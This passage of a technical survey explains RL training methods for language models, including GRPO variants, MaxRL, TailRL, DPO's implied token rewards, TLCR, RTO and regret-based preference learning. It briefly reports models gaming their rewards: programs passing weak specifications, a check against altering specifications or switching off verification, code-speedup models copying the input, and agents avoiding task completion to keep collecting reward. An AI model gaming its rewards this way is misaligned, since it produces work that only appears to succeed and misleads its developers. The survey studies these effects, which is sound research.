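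If all eight responses are right or all eight are wrong, every label equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the group has no effect. If each response is right with probability q, the chance that a group of eight contains both labels is 1 − q⁸ − (1 − q)⁸. That is 99% at q = 0.5, 57% at q = 0.1 and 8% at q = 0.01, so most groups on the hardest of these prompts have no effect.

GRPO also keeps PPO's limit on the size of an update. Trainers often take several gradient steps on one batch of responses, and after the first step the policy differs from the one that generated them. The algorithm corrects for this by multiplying each advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. Once the ratio has moved too far in the desired direction, usually by 20%, the gradient for that token becomes 0. For example, the probability of a token in a correct response can rise from 10%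 to about 12% before this happens.

Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", removes two divisions from GRPO's formula. Liu and colleagues, who proposed it in 2025, dropped the division by the standard deviation because it inflates the advantages on prompts where nearly all labels agree. When one response in eight is correct, GRPO gives that response an advantage of 2.65, while Dr. GRPO gives it 0.875. Lambert points out a drawback: the prompts that lose weight include the hardest ones, where a rare success may be the most useful to learn from.

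The other division is by response length. Standard GRPO averages over the tokens in each response, so it penalizes each token less in a long failure than in a short one. A token in a 100-token failure gets a weight of −0.0058, while a token in a 1,000-token failure gets −0.00058. The derivation of the policy gradient does not include this division.

DAPO, which Yu and colleagues published in the same year, keeps the standard deviation but makes four other changes, which *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* summarises. It discards groups whose labels are all the same. It averages over all the tokens in a group at once, so a 1,000-token response counts ten times as much as a 100-token one instead of equally. It raises only the upper limit on the probability ratio, which lets the probability of unlikely tokens in correct responses increase more.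 Finally, it penalises responses gradually as they approach the length limit, so that running out of space is not treated the same as an ordinary wrong answer.

### One run in detail

For that thesis, Max Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs in Dafny, using GRPO advantages with DAPO's changes. The model wrote eight programs for each of 618 training tasks. A program got 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it built but failed verification, and 0 otherwise. It also got 0 if a check found that it had altered the specification or used a command that switches off verification. The run made about 200,000 calls to the verifier and went over the tasks 13 times.

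| Training step | Average training label | Average label on 265 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | not reported | 0.022 |
| 430 | 0.595 | 0.581 |
| 500 | 0.752 | 0.539 |

One label per program was clearly enough to train on. Over the last 70 steps, however, the training average rose by 0.157 while the held-out average fell by 0.042. The gap between them grew from 0.013 to 0.212, which Tan interprets as overfitting. The growing gap is stronger evidence of this than the fall in the held-out average. That fall is weak evidence alone because it is not much larger than the sampling error on 265 tasks, and it is measured from step 430, which had the best held-out result.

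These averages include partial credit for programs that build but fail verification, so they are not pass rates. An average of 0.581 could come from verifying 58.1% of programs and building none of the others, or from verifying 53.4% and building all the rest. The passes also overstate the model's skill, since some specifications were so weak that a trivial program satisfied them.

GRPO can give a program that earns partial credit the same advantage as one that earns full credit. Suppose one program in a group of eight builds without verifying and the other seven fail to build. The labels are 0.1 and seven zeros, and the program that builds gets an advantage of 2.65. If it had also verified, its label would have been ten times as large, but the standard deviation would have grown in proportion and the advantage would have been the same. The difference between the two labels matters only when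 both outcomes occur in the same group. This may have contributed to a pattern that Tan reports, in which the model converged towards templates that build but do not verify.

Tan then removed tasks with poor specifications and trained on 919 harder ones. The held-out average rose from 0.003 to 0.247 at step 120 and fell to 0.097 by step 150. This time the training average fell too, from 0.197 to 0.090, so overfitting does not explain the decline. Tan attributes the weaker learning partly to the lack of groups with mixed labels.

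### How much does each prompt count?

All prompts share the same parameters, so an update that helps on one prompt may hurt on another. How much each prompt contributes to the update therefore matters. For 0/1 labels, let q be the probability that the policy answers a prompt correctly. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) shows that several objectives have gradients of the form w(q) ∇q and differ only in the weight w.

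Maximising the average label gives every prompt a weight of 1. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the labels, which would be √(q(1 − q)) with unlimited samples, so its idealised weight is 1/√(q(1 − q)). Ordinary supervised learning maximises the log probability of the correct answer. Here, this *maximum likelihood* objective is log q, whose gradient is ∇q/q, so the weight is 1/q. The MaxRL method approximates this objective.

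The weights are different with only eight responses per prompt. For GRPO, the expected weight is the standard deviation of a group's labels, averaged over groups and then divided by q(1 − q). Many groups on hard prompts have a standard deviation of 0, which lowers that average.

| q | Average label | GRPO, idealised | GRPO, eight responses | MaxRL, eight responses | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
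| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 5.2 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 100 |

Idealised GRPO gives the hardest prompt in the table five times the weight of the easiest. With eight responses per prompt, the ratio is only 1.4. GRPO's weighting is also symmetric between success and failure, so a prompt with q = 0.99 gets as much weight as one with q = 0.01, while maximum likelihood gives the q = 0.99 prompt a weight of about 1.

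For a single prompt with 0/1 labels, normalising advantages doesn't change the direction of the expected gradient. But GRPO computes a separate standard deviation for each prompt, so the rescaling differs between prompts and changes the objective of the run as a whole. The claim by He et al. that normalising leaves the expected gradient unchanged and only rescales the learning rate therefore doesn't hold for the whole run.

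MaxRL has a close link to pass@k, the probability that at least one of k responses is correct, which equals 1 − (1 − q)^k. The logarithm has the series log q = −Σ (1 − q)^k / k, and taking gradients gives

∇log q = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

Maximising the average label keeps only the first term. Keeping the first T terms gives a weight of (1 − (1 − q)^T)/q, which grows from 1 towards 1/q as T increases.

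MaxRL estimates the first N terms of the series from N samples by summing the gradients of the correct responses and dividing by the number of correct responses, whereas REINFORCE divides by the number sampled. Tajwar and colleagues also subtract a baseline, which leaves one fewer term of the series in the estimate and makes the advantage (r_i − mean)/mean. For the arithmetic prompt, this gives +3 to each correct response and −1 to each wrong one. More samples reduce the noise in REINFORCE, but in MaxRL they also bring the objective closer to log q.

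Whether log q is the better goal depends on what the designer wants. Raising q from 0.01 to 0.02 improves log q as much as raising it from 0.5 to 1, though the second change produces far more correct first attempts. A rare success also gets a large weight even if the verifier accepted it by mistake. The case for MaxRL therefore depends heavily on experiments.

Tajwar and colleagues began with image classification, where they could compute maximum likelihood exactly. With enough samples, MaxRL closely matched exact training, while REINFORCE made little progress from a low starting accuracy. They then trained a small model on a million distinct mazes. MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze did better than RLOO with 128, and with 16 it did better than GRPO with 128. On GSM8K, with a 360-million-parameter model, GRPO and RLOO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes over the data. MaxRL overtook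 them after about 30 and ended higher.

The largest test used Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, about 50,000 mathematics prompts, and 16 responses per prompt. MaxRL matched or exceeded GRPO's pass@1 on all four benchmarks. It also improved pass@k over both GRPO and the untrained model in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. A MaxRL model needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times fewer samples than a GRPO model to reach the same pass@k, but this saving applies only if a perfect verifier picks out the correct response when the model is in use. These runs support giving hard prompts more weight than GRPO does. They do not test the full maximum likelihood objective, because with 16 responses the weight at q = 0.01 is about 14 instead of the 100 that objective would give.

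MaxRL requires 0/1 labels. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (TailRL; Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends it to graded labels between 0 and 1 by turning each label into yes-or-no questions, one for every threshold, such as whether the label is above 0.05 or above 0.9. The average label is the probability of exceeding a threshold, averaged over all thresholds. TailRL averages the logarithm of that probability instead. With 0/1 labels, the probability is the same at every threshold, so the objective reduces to log q. For graded labels, the expected best label among k responses replaces pass@k in the series.

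Each threshold has one unit of credit, which the responses with labels above it share equally. Suppose four Dafny programs get labels of 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 1. Three programs share the credit for thresholds below 0.1, so each gets 0.1/3 = 0.033. Only the verified program has a label above the thresholds from 0.1 to 1, so it gets another 0.9, for a total of 0.933. It counts 28 times as much as a program that only builds, compared with 10 times under the original labels.

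Ramasubramanian and colleagues report that TailRL learned to solve mazes from a starting success rate of 0.01%, while methods that maximise the average label failed. When the task was to make code run faster, models trained with GRPO and RLOO ended up copying the input program. The best of 1,024 programs from the TailRL model ran 7.7 times faster than the original.

### Labels as classes

The methods so far multiply a gradient by the label, treated as a number. Other methods treat the label as a category, as in training a spam filter. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards as Labels*, motivate this with a side effect of GRPO's probability ratio. If a token in a correct response has become less likely since sampling, the ratio shrinks the gradient that would raise its probability again. If a token in a wrong response has become more likely, the ratio enlarges the gradient that would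 lower its probability, without limit. The effect is large only for tokens whose probability has changed by more than 20%. Among these, the average gradient size was 0.69 for tokens that had become less likely in correct responses and 1.36 for tokens that had become more likely in wrong ones, compared with about 1 for most tokens. Both groups are very small, making up 0.22% of the tokens in correct responses and 0.34% of those in wrong ones. Another 4.83% of the tokens in correct responses had become less likely by a smaller amount, and their average gradient size was 0.98.

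Their method, REAL, gives each response a score s, the average over its tokens of log(new probability / old probability). A positive score means that training has made the response more likely. The loss is

log(1 + Σ e^(−s/τ) over correct responses) + log(1 + Σ e^(s/τ) over wrong responses),

where τ is a constant. Reducing it moves the scores of correct responses above 0 and those of wrong responses below 0. With τ = 0.5, the first update on the arithmetic prompt gives each correct response a weight of 2/3 and each wrong one a weight of −2/7. The weights shrink as the scores move to the right side of 0, and no weight can exceed 1/τ = 2. Unlike GRPO, REAL also learns from a group of eight wrong responses, giving each a weight of −2/9.

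On six mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with REAL averaged 52.6%, compared with 43.1% for GRPO and 45.9% for DAPO. GSPO, a variant of GRPO that uses one ratio for the whole response, came closest at 51.9%. The logarithm of that ratio is REAL's score s, so most of the improvement over GRPO may come from scoring whole responses, with the classification loss adding less than a point. With a 7-billion-parameter model, REAL led GSPO by 1.7 points.

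*Implicit Actor Critic Coupling via a Supervised Learning Framework for RLVR* (Li, Chen et al., 2025) trains the policy to predict the label. The method, PACS, computes β log(π/π_ref) for each response, where π_ref is a recent copy of the policy, and subtracts the average for the other responses in the group. The logistic function turns this score into a predicted probability that the response is correct, and the loss measures how far the prediction is from the label.

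When π and π_ref are equal, every score is 0 and every prediction is one half. The gradient of the prediction loss then weights each response by β times its RLOO advantage, which is its label minus the mean label of the other responses. PACS therefore starts out as an ordinary policy gradient, but differs later because its updates shrink as the predictions approach the labels.

The PACS gradient is generally not zero when all the labels in a group agree. Li and colleagues also state that PACS keeps learning from such groups, steering the policy away from wrong responses when every label is 0, but the calculation behind this claim leaves out the subtraction of the other responses' scores. With the subtraction, the scores in a group always sum to 0, so they cannot all fall together. The part of the gradient that improves the predictions is then identical for eight correct responses and eight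 wrong ones, and it draws the scores towards one another. The other part, which comes from the choice of responses to sample, lowers the probability of every response in the group, even if all are correct.

The results with an 8-billion-parameter model are mixed. PACS had a higher pass@1 than GRPO on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (57.6% versus 54.6%) and a higher pass@64 on the harder BeyondAIME benchmark (64.0% versus 57.6%). But GRPO had a higher pass@64 on the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions (99.7% versus 97.4%).

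### Replacing the sampled answer with its probability

Part of the noise in a label comes from sampling the final answer. After "378 − 50 =", the policy gets a label of 1 in 70% of attempts and 0 in the rest, although the working is the same each time. Zhou and colleagues remove this noise with VeriFree. The policy generates only the working, z. The trainer then appends the reference answer, y*, and computes π(y*|z), the probability that the policy gives that answer after z. This probability, 0.7 in the example, replaces the label.

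If exactly one string counts as correct, the two rewards have the same average, because a label that is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise has mean 0.7. The expected gradients are also equal, and Zhou and colleagues prove that, for a single sample, VeriFree's estimate never has higher variance than the label-based one. VeriFree's gradient has one part that makes the working more likely and another that makes the reference answer more likely after that working. Both parts are weighted by π(y*|z), so a response has little influence if its working makes the reference answer unlikely.

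The method can also learn from groups in which an answer checker would give every response the same label. Even if all eight sampled answers are wrong, the model might have assigned the correct answer a probability of 20% after one chain of reasoning and 1% after another.

The equality fails when several answers are correct. Suppose the reference is 8/5, and after sound working the policy writes 1.6 with probability 0.6 and 8/5 with probability 0.3. A checker that recognises both forms would give an average label of 0.9, but VeriFree gives 0.3, so VeriFree also trains the policy to use the reference's notation. This did little harm in one comparison on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects. A 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from 33.3% to 46.9% with VeriFree and to 47.0% with a second language model as the verifier, which VeriFree does not need to keep in memory.

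In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the logarithm of the same probability in a method called JEPO. They aim to maximize the logarithm of the reference answer's average probability over all possible working, which matches MaxRL's objective when only one answer is correct. JEPO's simplest version averages the logarithms instead, which gives a lower value. If two equally likely pieces of working give the answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average probability is 0.5, but averaging the logarithms corresponds to a probability of 0.3. Averaging the probabilities over several samples before taking the logarithm narrows the gap.

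JEPO also trains the model on the reference answer with full weight, whether the reasoning before it is good or bad. Zhou and colleagues object that this can teach a model to write a correct answer that contradicts its own reasoning, and they cite earlier results in which such methods performed worse than training with a verifier. Tang and colleagues report that JEPO performs as well as training on verifier labels in mathematics with checkable answers. They also apply it to proofs, where a sampled response would almost never match the reference word for word. JEPO outperformed imitation of the reference proofs, but they measured the likelihood the model assigned to those proofs, not whether the model's own proofs were valid.

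## How does this differ from preferences, and from feedback on single tokens?

Feedback on a language model's output can score one item or compare two, and in either case the items can be whole responses or parts of them. A verifier label scores a whole response. In ordinary preference data, a judge reads two complete responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, without marking where it is better. Preference data therefore give no more detail about single tokens than verifier labels do.

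Feedback on part of a response can also be either a score or a comparison. *TLCR* (Token-Level Continuous Reward, 2024) scores every token. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons between unfinished solutions.

### Scores, comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

Most preference training assumes the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. Every item has a score, and the probability that one item beats another is the logistic function, written σ, of the difference between their scores. Rafailov and colleagues use a version in which a response's score is the sum of its token rewards, as do Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*:

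P(A preferred to B) = σ(sum of A's token rewards − sum of B's token rewards).

Suppose Response 3 to the arithmetic prompt receives a reward of 1 for its correct multiplication and Response 7 receives 0. The model predicts that a judge picks Response 3 in 73% of comparisons. The formula uses only each response's total reward, so moving the whole reward to the last token would not change the prediction.

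Chatterji and colleagues used the same curve for an absolute label, but the chance that the label is 1 depends on the response's own score. The table compares the two kinds of feedback for two weak responses and two strong ones, whose scores are 6 points higher.

| | Scores −3 and −4 | Scores 3 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a judge prefers the first response | 73% | 73% |
| Chance that each response gets a label of 1 | 5% and 2% | 95% and 88% |

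Adding 6 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change which responses are preferred, but it can mean that a response that was almost certain to be rejected will probably be accepted. If all eight responses to a prompt are wrong, an answer checker returns eight zeros. Comparing the same responses in pairs gives 28 judgements, each with a winner, but they don't show that every response failed.

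The missing constant does not affect which policy is best, and GRPO also discards it when it subtracts the group's mean label. But a developer who has the labels can still see the success rate and use it to replace a prompt that is too hard or decide whether the model is ready for use.

### When the size of a difference matters

Comparisons can also hide how much better one response is than another. This loss can change which policy looks best, as Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, show. They consider a model that cannot tell three prompts apart and must use one strategy for all of them. Here is their example with specific numbers:

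| | Direct | Cautious | Unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value on prompt 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Value on prompt 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Value on prompt 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Total value | 2 | 2.6 | 1 |
| Comparisons won | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The cautious strategy has the highest total value, but the direct one wins more comparisons. Standard preference training amounts to counting wins in this setting, so it selects the direct strategy. Training on the scores would instead select the cautious one.

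Zhao and colleagues think this problem arises when reasoning models backtrack, meaning they recheck and revise their work. Backtracking wastes effort on easy problems but helps solve hard ones. For 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they paired a correct response that backtracked with a correct one that did not, and asked Gemini 2.0 Pro to choose as a human judge would. It chose the response without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases, whereas an answer checker would have scored both responses 1. The backtracking responses were also longer, so their length may explain the result.

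Their general theorem covers any pretrained model and any training algorithm. For some objective, even unlimited error-free comparisons leave the trained model worse than the best available one, by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of strategies. This worst-case result assumes that training only teaches the model which of its existing strategies to use on which prompt. A small number of absolute scores keeps the factor below a constant. The problem also disappears in the usual RLVR situation, where success is all-or-nothing and judges may declare ties, because any two outputs that aren't tied then differ by exactly 1.

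Noise can reveal the size of a difference, as Skalse and colleagues showed, but only if the learner knows the *link function*, the formula that turns rewards into choice probabilities. Zhao and colleagues consider another link, under which an item's chance of winning is proportional to its value. The better item then has a two-thirds chance of winning whether the values are 0.02 and 0.01 or 0.8 and 0.4. Comparisons therefore reveal only the ratio of the values, and Zhao and colleagues prove that preference training can again end far from the best policy.

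### DPO, one token at a time

DPO trains the policy π directly on pairs of responses that judges have compared. It gives each response y the score β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where π_ref is the reference policy, and adjusts π until the Bradley-Terry model predicts the judges' choices well from these scores. Rafailov and colleagues obtain the same training objective when they treat each token, rather than the whole response, as an action.

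They start from the usual goal, which is to maximise the trajectory reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference policy. For each prefix s, let V(s) be the most that any policy can achieve from there, with the penalty included. If token a extends s to s′, the best policy π* satisfies

β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

Adding this up over a complete response cancels all the intermediate values, and V is 0 at the end, so

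β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) = total reward − V(prompt).

Both responses in a pair share a prompt, so V(prompt) cancels when they are compared. Applying the Bradley-Terry model to sums of token rewards therefore gives DPO's objective, with the same data and code.

The left side of the first equation is the *implied reward* of a token. For the arithmetic prompt, suppose β is 1 and only the last token earns a reward, equal to the label. Suppose also the reference policy succeeds 25% of the time from the prompt and 70% from the prefix ending in "378 − 50 =". V is then the logarithm of the average of e^label, which is log(0.25e + 0.75) = 0.36 at the prompt and log(0.7e + 0.3) = 0.79 at the prefix.

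| Part of the response | Original reward | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the prefix | 0 | 0.43 |
| Then writing 328 | 1 | 0.21 |
| Then writing 338 | 0 | −0.79 |

The implied rewards differ from the original ones by potential shaping, with V as the potential. Each implied reward measures how much a token improves the prospects of success, so the multiplication gets credit even though its original reward was 0. Every way of dividing the same labels among the tokens gives the same implied rewards, including the one that assigned 5 to a wrong subtraction. The 0.43 therefore doesn't show that any judge approved of the multiplication, or that the designer meant to reward it.

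A negative implied reward doesn't necessarily mark a mistake either. The average implied reward over tokens sampled from the reference policy is negative unless the two policies match. After the prefix in the example, the average is 0.7 × 0.21 − 0.3 × 0.79 = −0.09. Rafailov and colleagues use this to explain why DPO often makes even the preferred responses less likely. Developers usually train the reference policy on those responses first, so the negative average applies to them.

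The equations describe the exact optimum, which a model trained on finite data only approximates. To show that the approximation can locate errors, Rafailov and colleagues altered a summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. A DPO-trained model gave the altered tokens lower implied rewards, while the rewards for other tokens changed little. This is an illustration without an error rate.

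One test of the implied rewards was to search for responses with a high total, which amounts to searching for responses that the DPO model finds likely. Keeping five candidates at each step raised the win rate against reference summaries by 10–15%. Searching more widely made the summaries much longer and worse, so a very high implied reward is not a reliable sign of quality.

### Scores for single tokens

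People rarely label single tokens, because the work is slow and most words mean little on their own. TLCR derives the labels from edits by GPT-4, which reads a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, and improves the rejected response with as few edits as possible. A program then finds the smallest set of edits that turns the old text into the new one. TLCR labels the tokens that GPT-4 removed or replaced as negative, the tokens it inserted as positive, and the rest as neutral.

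A second model learns to predict these labels. If it gives a token a probability p of being positive, the token's reward is 2p − 1, which lies between −1 and 1.

These labels mark the text that has to change, which can include more than the original mistake. Response 5 to the arithmetic prompt reads "27 × 14 = 388; 388 − 50 = 338". A minimal correction replaces three numbers, so all three become negative examples. Only the first is a mistake, since the second copies it and the third is the correct result of 388 − 50.

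A 7-billion-parameter model trained with TLCR scored 5.04 on MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. PPO with one reward per response scored 4.68, and TLCR with rewards fixed at −1, 0 and 1 scored 4.89. A control that used GPT-4's revisions as ordinary preference pairs scored only 4.21, so access to the revised text does not explain the gain. However, GPT-4 gave TLCR extra information about where the faults were, and it also graded the test. In a small human evaluation, TLCR's responses received 45% of the votes in a four-way choice. The predictor's reported accuracy of 81.4% measures agreement with labels derived from GPT-4's edits, not human judgments.

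Unlike a single label, token rewards also create an incentive to change response length. When *TLCR* removed all negative rewards, the policy wrote longer responses to collect more positive ones. Without positive rewards, it wrote shorter responses to avoid penalties.

### Token rewards from response preferences

Other methods use no token labels. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, train a model that gives each token a reward between 0 and 1. They combine each response's token rewards into a score and adjust the model until the scores reproduce a known ranking of several responses.

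The result depends on how Yang and colleagues combine the token rewards. If every token earns 0.5, a sum gives 50 to a response of 100 tokens and 60 to one of 120, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the longer response nearly always wins. An average removes this bias. They also try a soft maximum, which lets one crucial token dominate, and a soft minimum, which emphasises the weakest token. Because the ranking compares whole responses, much of the detail in the token rewards comes from the choice of method. In a 2025 update, they describe a follow-up method that rewards complete segments of text, because they had come to regard single tokens as too fine a unit. They report that it scored 49.3 on the Arena-Hard benchmark, compared with 36.6 for one reward per response.

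In *DPO Meets PPO*, Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) first train a DPO model on response preferences. They then train a separate policy with PPO, using the DPO model's implied reward for each token and the usual penalty for drifting. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), also uses a small reward model to score the whole response, which discourages extreme lengths. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, RTO achieved a length-controlled win rate of 27.0% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, compared with 19.5% for PPO with a single reward and 17.4% for DPO alone.

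Zhong and colleagues explain the advantage of token rewards by counting how many responses a learner must try before it finds the best one. Let A be the vocabulary size and π* an expert policy. A response's reward is log π*(response), the sum of the expert's log-probabilities for its tokens. ξ describes how strongly the expert favours its best response, whose probability is at least A^(−ξ).

A learner that sees only the reward for each complete response has to try all A^H responses, where A is the vocabulary size and H is the horizon. With token rewards, it can rule out many at once. A prefix becomes less probable as it grows, so once its probability falls below A^(−ξ), no response that begins with it can be the best. Zhong and colleagues conclude that A^min(ξ+1, H) tries are enough. For A = 50,000, H = 100 and ξ = 1, this would reduce the number of tries from about 10^470 to 2.5 billion.

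Their count of the prefixes to rule out is too low because they overlook that such prefixes can occur at every length. Suppose there are two possible tokens, H is 100, and the expert gives the right token a probability of 99.5% at each step. The best response then has a probability of 0.61, so ξ = 1 satisfies the assumption, and the formula gives a limit of four tries. But each try reveals the right tokens only up to its first mistake, since everything after that belongs to another branch. If the learner has to guess the remaining tokens, it gains about two per try and needs about 50 tries. A correct bound is H × A^(ξ+1), because at most A^ξ prefixes of each length have a probability of at least A^(−ξ), and each has A continuations. The bound is 400 here, still far below 2^100.

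A more serious objection is that RTO estimates token rewards from preferences between whole responses, while the theorem gives the learner the expert's true token rewards. Those estimates can't contain more information about the judges' preferences than the comparisons did, so the theorem's saving does not carry over to RTO. He and colleagues likewise ask whether the improvements from methods such as RTO come from modelling tokens or from additional information.

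RTO could still learn faster without any new information. If the implied rewards are accurate, they assign credit to the tokens that changed the chance of success, which makes each update less noisy. The benchmark results fit this explanation, but RTO and PPO also used different reward models, which could also explain the difference.

### Preferences as regret

When judges compare unfinished responses, their choice may depend little on the reward so far. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two paths on a grid, each two steps long, where each step has a reward of −1. One path leads towards the goal and the other away from it. Both have a total reward of −2, so the Bradley-Terry model on rewards predicts an even split, but most people would prefer the path towards the goal.

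The two paths differ in *regret*, which is the best return available from the start of a path, minus both the sum of the rewards along the path and the best return available from its end. The path towards the goal has a regret of 0, and the other has a regret of 4 because it wastes two steps and needs two more to get back. If the score is negative regret, the logistic function predicts that 98% of judgements favour the path towards the goal. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), which introduced the regret model, found that it fits human preferences better than accumulated reward does. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that accumulated reward remains appealing because it is simpler and much research builds on it.

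The two models make the same predictions for ordinary preference data. Two complete text responses to one prompt start from the same state, and no reward remains after either ends, so the difference in regret equals the difference in total reward. In agent tasks, the models' predictions can differ because regret excludes luck. Two agents that send the same query from the same state have the same regret for that step, even if one receives a more useful reply.

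Knox and colleagues also ask what happens if judges express regret while the trainer assumes accumulated reward. The trainer then learns the optimal advantage, which is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. Using this advantage as a reward leads to the same best policy, but if the learned values are off by a constant, the policy can change. The comparisons use fragments of equal length, so adding 0.1 to every step changes no preference, but it can make an agent avoid finishing its task to keep collecting reward. Subtracting a constant can make it finish too early. In 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, an agent trained on the learned reward performed differently from one that chose the action with the highest learned advantage. Whether the learned reward favoured continuing or stopping predicted the better method in 73 of those runs.

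*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023), by Hejna and colleagues, trains a policy on regret-based preferences without a reward model or reinforcement learning. It replaces the optimal advantage with the policy's own log-probabilities. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) describes a version with a penalty for drifting from a reference policy, in which the advantage has the same form as DPO's implied reward. For complete responses to one prompt, this version amounts to DPO. For unfinished responses, the sum of implied rewards includes the value V at the end of each fragment, which doesn't cancel when fragments are compared. Applying DPO to fragments therefore assumes that judges consider how each response could continue.

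*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tries this by cutting the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one and keeping the original preference. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the change raised DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.9% to 24.7%. With an instruction-tuned Llama model, it lowered the Arena-Hard win rate from 36.3% to 29.1%.

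A regret model must also specify which policy finishes the response. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) criticizes Hejna and colleagues for equating negative regret with the optimal advantage. The optimal advantage assumes a perfect continuation, whereas the 2025 paper defines regret using the policy that produced the data. Suppose two responses begin with "27 × 14 = 378" and "27 × 14 = 368". A perfect solver would correct the error in the second, so without a penalty for length or drift, both fragments have an optimal advantage of 0. An ordinary model might succeed 70% of the time from the first and 5% from the second. Their regrets are then 0.3 and 0.95, and the predicted probability of preferring the first is 66%.

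Kim and colleagues adopt this definition in Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO). Under this definition, a judge's preference depends on what the judge expects to happen next. In one of their examples, a judge who expects a good continuation prefers one fragment, and a judge who expects a bad continuation prefers the other.

### The modelling choices

The table lists what each approach assumes. Aggregation means how the rewards of the parts combine into a score for the whole item.

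| Approach | Unit of feedback | Absolute or relative | Link function | Aggregation | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | Whole response | Absolute | None | None needed | False positives and false negatives |
| Logistic label | Whole trajectory | Absolute | Logistic | Weighted sum of features | Random labels |
| Bradley-Terry preferences, including DPO | Two whole responses | Relative | Logistic | Sum of token rewards | Judges who do not follow the assumed curve |
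| Preference-grounded guidance | Several whole responses | Relative | Logistic, extended to rankings | Sum, average, soft maximum or soft minimum | Aggregation that does not suit the task |
| RTO | Two whole responses | Relative | Logistic | Sum of DPO's implied rewards | DPO's errors, carried over to tokens |
| TLCR | Single token | Absolute, derived from a revision | Predicted probability, rescaled to between −1 and 1 | Sum during training | Edits that mark more than the original mistake |
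| Contrastive Preference Learning | Two fragments | Relative | Logistic | Sum of optimal advantages | Assuming a perfect continuation |
| RePO | Two unfinished responses | Relative | Logistic | Sum of negative regrets | Wrong assumptions about the continuation |

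## How many more trajectories does one label each require than a reward at every step?

A single label per trajectory gives less information about individual steps than a reward at every step, so a learner that has only labels should need more trajectories. How many more depends on *coverage*, which is how well the sampled data include what a better policy would do. Researchers measure coverage as a ratio of probabilities, either for single steps or for whole trajectories.

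### Covering steps or whole trajectories

Suppose an agent sets 20 switches in order, each to on or off, and at every step it sees only which switch comes next. The logged data come from a policy that flips a coin for each switch. The best policy always sets each switch to one particular position.

*State-action coverage* compares how often the two policies take a given action in a given state, using the largest ratio at any step. A low ratio means good coverage. The best policy chooses the right setting of each switch every time and the data policy chooses it half of the time, so the ratio is 2 at every step. *Trajectory coverage* compares the probabilities of complete trajectories. The best policy always produces the same sequence of 20 settings, while the data policy produces that sequence once in 2^20 attempts on average, so the ratio is 1,048,576. With H switches, the two measures are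 2 and 2^H.

State-action coverage is usually enough for a learner that sees a reward at every step. Each setting of each of the 20 switches appears in about half of the logged trajectories, so the learner can evaluate the switches separately. A label gives a single score for all 20 settings together, and the data almost certainly doesn't include the best combination. Many researchers therefore expected learning from labels to require exponentially more data.

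### Fitting step rewards to totals

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that expectation wrong when the label is a sum of step rewards. The proof covers offline learning, in which the learner has only a fixed set of logged trajectories. It assumes that each trajectory comes with the exact total of its step rewards and that the true reward function belongs to a known set of candidates.

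The algorithm splits the data in half. On one half, it uses least squares to choose the candidate reward function whose step rewards, summed over each trajectory, best fit the recorded totals. It uses that function to fill in a reward at every step of the other half, then runs any offline method that expects step rewards.

The switches have 40 unknown rewards, two for each switch. But the total depends on only 21 numbers: the total with every switch off, and the change from turning each switch on. Without noise, 21 trajectories determine these numbers if no trajectory's equation follows from the others. The learner can then set every switch correctly, even if no logged sequence came close to the best one. The other 19 numbers are the values of a potential at the 19 states after the first, so they don't affect any policy's average total.

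Theorem 1 covers the general case. Let J(π) be the average total of policy π under the true rewards and Ĵ(π) its average under the fitted ones, with totals between 0 and 1. Given n logged trajectories, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy satisfies

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ c × H^(3/2) × √(C × log(N/δ) / n),

where C is the state-action coverage of π, N is the number of candidate reward functions, and c is a constant. An error of at most ε therefore takes about H³C/ε² trajectories, times the logarithm. Doubling the horizon multiplies this by eight, whereas it would square a number such as 2^H.

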